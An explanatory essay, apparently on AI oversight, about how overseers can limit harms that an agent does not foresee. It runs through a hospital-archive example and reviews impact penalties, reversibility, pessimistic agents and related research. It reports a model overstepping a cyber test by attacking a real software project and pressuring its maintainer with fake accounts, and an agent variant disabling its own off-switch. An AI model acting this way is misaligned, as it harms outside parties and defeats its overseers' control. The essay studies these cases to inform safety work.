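Investigation prevents harm only if the agent or someone else acts on the findings. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the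 test and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attack caused no harm outside the test.

The obvious explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, and some evidence supports this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replays the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. An agent that reasons like this could also explain away the results of its own investigation. For example, the hospital group's agent might find the clinic in the access log and decide that the entry was left over from a test.

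Mistaking real people for simulated ones does not seem to explain all of the attacks, however. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. In those situations, further investigation would probably have added little to what the model could already say. But its answer does not prove that it had the harm in mind during the attack, because the question may have made it consider something it ignored while working.

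These cases are easier for an overseer with a perfect reporter. If the overseer had asked "Will this harm a real person?" before the attack, the answer would probably have been yes, and people could have stopped it. In the archive example, the honest answer to the same question is no until somebody investigates. An agent that discovers a harm may still go ahead, so its findings have to reach someone who can block the plan.

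## Must oversight demand knowledge, or can it limit action instead?

The hospital group's agent may investigate carefully and still not find the scanner. Overseers could respond in at least three ways. They could treat such harms as failures of competence, separate from whether an AI system is on their side. They could refuse every plan until the system has found out more. Or they could let the system act without full knowledge, but only in ways that limit the damage.

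### Is an unforeseen harm a failure of alignment?

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. The assistant may buy apples when the employer prefers oranges, or may not know enough about the world to recognise that an action has a bad side effect. Christiano counts both as mistakes that an aligned assistant can make, so more knowledge would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

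By this definition, the group's agent is aligned even if it deletes the archive, as long as it was sincerely trying to cut costs without hurting anyone. The effect on the clinic's patients is the same whether or not the agent is aligned, but the remedy differs. Better access to logs and manuals helps a well-meaning agent, but gives a hostile one more information it could use to do harm. Christiano prefers the narrow definition because he thinks a broader one would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. His point about techniques seems stronger than his point about urgency, since ignorance can do as much harm as bad motives, and just as soon.

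Motive and competence are also hard to separate when an agent is ignorant because it did not look. Christiano's assistant decides whether to ask a question by weighing how important the decision is, how confident he already is, and how annoying the question would be. He may misjudge this and stay silent when he should have asked, which is again a mistake of competence. But suppose training rewarded an agent for finishing tasks until it stopped reading access logs. It would behave just like an agent that had misjudged the value of the logs, and both would honestly answer that they expected no harm. Before people blame a harm on incompetence, they need to check whether training taught the agent not to look.

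### Plans that nobody understands

ARC's narrow reporter would not flag an advertisement that leads a viewer to devote his life to paperclips. More generally, according to Christiano and colleagues, the reporter cannot distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand.

The proposed defence relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose the viewer could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. After 999 of them, he would consider a life of making paperclips a waste, and after one he would consider it wonderful. An AI that consults only the man who saw that one advertisement will conclude that it should help him make paperclips. If it averages over all the futures that looked equally good to him beforehand, it will find that 99.9 per cent of his possible selves disagree. The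 reporter does not have to explain the advertisement, and the viewer does not have to understand how it works or even learn that anyone manipulated him.

To defend him against a deliberate attacker, the AI must also consider what else the attacker might have done. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as sophisticated as the attacker can do this, since the attacker had to work out the effects of many advertisements to choose one. They concede that an AI completely unaware that there might be an adversary cannot defend anyone. They think the most likely case is perhaps an AI that can reason about an adversary in general terms but not about any particular action the adversary considered. They hope that general reasoning would be enough, which they call plausible but far from certain.

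Even if an AI knew as much as attackers do, accidents could still happen. An attacker has to know about a harm to choose it, so an equally knowledgeable AI has a chance of foreseeing it. But an accident can cause a harm that nobody knew was possible. The scanner, for example, would stop working even if nobody knew that it needed the archive.

Comparing futures can also give the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure, and that a small change has no obvious immediate effect but slowly drives them crazy. If an AI considers many possible atmospheres, people go crazy in most of them, so the average suggests that going crazy is where sound human reflection leads. The ordinary atmosphere then looks like the suspicious exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of keeping people in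 the conditions they are adapted to, and would have the AI act conservatively when it is unsure. They regard the danger as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than a problem with alignment as such. Still, their remedy is to restrict what the AI does, because no better report is available in this case.

### What a duty to inquire would cost

Reading the access log takes a minute and would save the clinic's scans, but a rule that overseers reject any plan the system has not investigated must also set how much investigation is enough, because inquiry has no natural end. Suppose the deletion has a 5 per cent chance of doing harm, and each check reveals half of the remaining dangers. About 0.16 per cent remains after five checks and 0.005 per cent after ten, but no number of checks brings the chance to zero. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of one check,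 the first check prevents an average loss equal to the burden of 2.5 checks, the second 1.25 and the third only 0.6. A sensible investigator therefore stops after two, with a 1.25 per cent chance of harm remaining. This calculation assumes that somebody knows the figures, which are hardest to estimate for dangers nobody has thought of.

Inquiry can also do harm. To find out who needs the old scans, the agent may have to read patients' records or see which doctors opened which files, and it can leak whatever it reads. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a guard against such leaks. Once an agent has read data, the guard requires a person's approval for any later action that could send information outside, unless it goes to an approved destination. They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action. The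 guard would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. An agent with a duty to read widely, though, will more often hold data that its later messages could expose.

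What an AI learns by inquiring may be dangerous. A map of which machines depend on which folders helps a careful agent avoid breaking those machines, but it also helps a saboteur choose what to break. An AI cannot use information it lacks to harm people, and a duty to inquire removes some of that protection. The duty therefore suits a well-meaning but ignorant agent best, and overseers may be unsure whether their AI fits that description.

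Finally, inquiry makes it hard to meet ARC's condition that the modified model must run in similar time to the original. A reporter can meet this condition because it reads off what the predictor has already computed, but an investigation needs new computation and new observations. If the agent plans for a minute and investigates for an hour, the job takes 61 times as long. Christiano and colleagues worry that if unsafe systems work very well, someone will have strong incentives to build them, and a large delay from investigating adds to those incentives. A developer can routinely check the log and still compete, but an open-ended investigation probably requires a rule that binds competitors too.

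### Steps that people can reverse

The agent could rename the archive for a month instead of deleting it, and restore the old name if the clinic calls about its scanner.

Whether such a step is really reversible depends on more than the files. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent (or whoever it acts for) must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Applied to the archive, they give:

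| Step | Full record of the earlier state? | Can the agent restore it alone? | Has no outsider seen or acted on the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the archive when a backup company has a copy | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Rename the archive for a month | Yes | Yes | No, if the clinic sends patients home |
| Send the list of files to a storage company for a quote | Yes | No, because the company has read the list | No |

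Restoring the earlier state can do damage by erasing later changes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. In another test, removing a table that the agent had added to a database also removed a row added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

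People also disagree about which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 rated the tool as harder to undo. The two sets of ratings differed partly in their assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. Their system puts any action it does not recognise in the least reversible class and so requests approval for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a method that searches for actions that would undo a proposed one and blocks the proposal if it finds too little. The search relies on annotations of which actions undo which. An annotation that "restore" reverses "delete" would be correct for the files but would not account for the patients sent home.

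A reversible mistake still does harm until somebody reverses it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restarted 12 models from the moment just after an agent had made a mistake. To recover fully, a model had to correct the mistake, finish the task and, in tasks with a live simulated user, tell the user what had happened. The best model recovered fully in 16 per cent of cases without help and 27 per cent with repair instructions. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original mistake in place, which in some runs was a duplicate payment. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 mistakes and proved that 15 could not be repaired. Where they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself.

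An agent may also be less careful when it knows an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated several tests using an action that the agent could undo. In one, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often than when the action was irreversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the issue in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If the plan includes watching the results, someone other than the agent should probably do it.

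### A penalty for large changes

Impact measures discourage an agent from changing too much, without requiring its designers to list bad side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed one called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They observed that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. For example, spilled paint in a factory makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve a varied set of goals may therefore avoid damage that its designers never considered.

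Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do at an extra goal i if it takes action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is the total change across the extra goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets how cautious it is. Here is an invented example for the archive:

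| Extra goal | Do nothing | Delete the archive | Compress the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a doctor an old scan | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Store a large new file | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Send the monthly report | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Deletion has a penalty of 8 + 3 = 11 and compression has one of 1 + 2 = 3. Suppose deletion earns a reward of 1, compression earns 0.8, and λ is 0.67, the paper's default. Deletion then scores 1 − 0.67 × 11/20 = 0.63 and compression scores 0.8 − 0.67 × 3/20 = 0.70, so the agent compresses the archive even though it knows nothing about the clinic. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, which would preserve abilities it is about to lose.

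Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. An AUP agent with an accurate model of its world achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent failed in three, for example by pushing a crate into a corner and being unable to get it back out. A simpler version without such a model needed as few as five random goals, but it disabled its own off-switch. This version compares acting now with waiting one step, and after waiting, the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. At the paper's settings, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. Forecasting several steps ahead fixes this, but it makes the method depend on a predictor again.

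In the archive example, the agent can foresee that it will no longer be able to show anyone the old scans. If its predictor misses the scanner, the scanner's failure adds nothing to the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used AUP in larger simulated worlds, where a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. But as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out, the method tracks the agent's own abilities, not other people's. If the agent moved the archive to a place that only it could open, all three of its scores might stay the same even though the clinic lost its scans. Adding the clinic's abilities to the formula would help, but the designers would have to know about the clinic.

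The formula also gives no guidance on how large λ should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers and adjust λ after each decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm people will tolerate, and η scales each adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, each harmful decision raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so λ stays level on average when one decision in 20 does harm. In a text adventure game, a target of 10 per cent led to ethical violations in 10.9 per cent of steps, compared with 21.5 per cent without the penalty.

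This makes caution depend on the harm that people observe. If nobody connects the broken scanner with the deletion, the formula counts the decision as harmless and makes the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method needs a harmless fallback action and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. They also prove that if losses are discovered up to D decisions late, the guaranteed limit on the average loss rises by D divided by the number of decisions so far. A delay of a few decisions therefore hardly matters, but the guarantee is worthless if nearly every loss is still hidden.

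### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent to avoid dangers that nobody has specified. The agent has many models of the world and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best:

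choose π to maximise the minimum of V_ν(π) over all models ν in the set.

V_ν(π) is the reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true. Suppose the agent assigns 60 per cent probability to a model in which nobody needs the archive, 30 per cent to one in which a few doctors would miss it slightly, and 6 per cent to one in which a machine needs it. If β is 0.85, the set needs only the first two models, so the agent ignores the machine. If β is 0.95, the set also includes the third model, and deletion looks disastrous. The agent then chooses something else or defers to a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that acts in its place.

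Here the agent had the machine in mind. Cohen and Hutter's main safety result also covers events that the designers cannot describe. Take any event that has never happened. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Past observations cannot count against this model, because the event has never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set, so the worst case for causing the event is zero and the agent avoids it or defers. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

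1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true model and c is the probability of the gloomy model relative to the true one. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Even so, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less often.

The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and nobody can compute the policy for a realistic world. The agent must also be able to identify the event from its own record of observations and actions. An archive that a scanner needs may look just like one that nothing needs. Once the mentor has deleted an archive that looks the same, the next deletion has a precedent, and the theorem offers no protection. Even if the agent defers to an administrator, the administrator may delete the archive because he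 hasn't heard of the scanner either.

Later work makes the same idea more practical or more precise. Developers often keep a trained model close to an imitation of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) observes that an ordinary imitation rules out an action only when the evidence shows the person would never take it, while a pessimistic one also rules out actions the person might never take. The two differ most in unfamiliar situations, where the imitation has the least information about what the person would do. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to earn a high reward where some errors are irreversible, while asking a mentor for help in a shrinking share of its decisions.

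*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) covers the case without a mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Plaut proves that the agent cannot explore safely if every situation is far from anything familiar. Both of Plaut's results rely on some similarity between situations, and the second assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes. The clinic's archive looks like dozens that the agent has safely deleted, so the agent has no reason to ask or abstain.

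### The archive and the office air

The archive is a favourable case for limiting action, because the failure shows up quickly and the people affected know whom to call. ARC's atmosphere example suggests a harder case. Suppose a model controls the ventilation in thousands of office buildings and makes a small change that saves energy. Over ten years, the change slightly impairs the judgement of the people who work there. Nobody knows about this effect, and no study has looked for it.

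| Response | The archive | The office air |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the system's competence | Better records reveal the clinic but perhaps not the scanner | Nobody can teach the model about the effect until somebody discovers it |
| Require inquiry | The log reveals the clinic, and a live test reveals the scanner | Existing records reveal nothing, and a new study could take ten years |
| Limit action | The scans survive, but the clinic may lose a morning's appointments | A small first stage affects fewer people, but a short one ends before the effect appears |

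For the archive, the best policy is probably to read the log, then rename the folder and wait a month before deleting anything. Reading the log first avoids needlessly interrupting the clinic's doctors, and the wait gives people time to discover a dependence that the log cannot show.

For the office air, reversibility protects much less. An engineer can restore the old ventilation in an afternoon, but that may not restore the judgement of people who have breathed the new air for ten years. AUP would measure little change in the model's own abilities, and a pessimistic agent would find plenty of precedents for small adjustments to ventilation. The company would do better to change only half the buildings, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest for years afterwards. It could then discover the harm even if nobody had predicted it or understood how it works. But somebody has to choose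 what to measure, and they may not choose errors at work.
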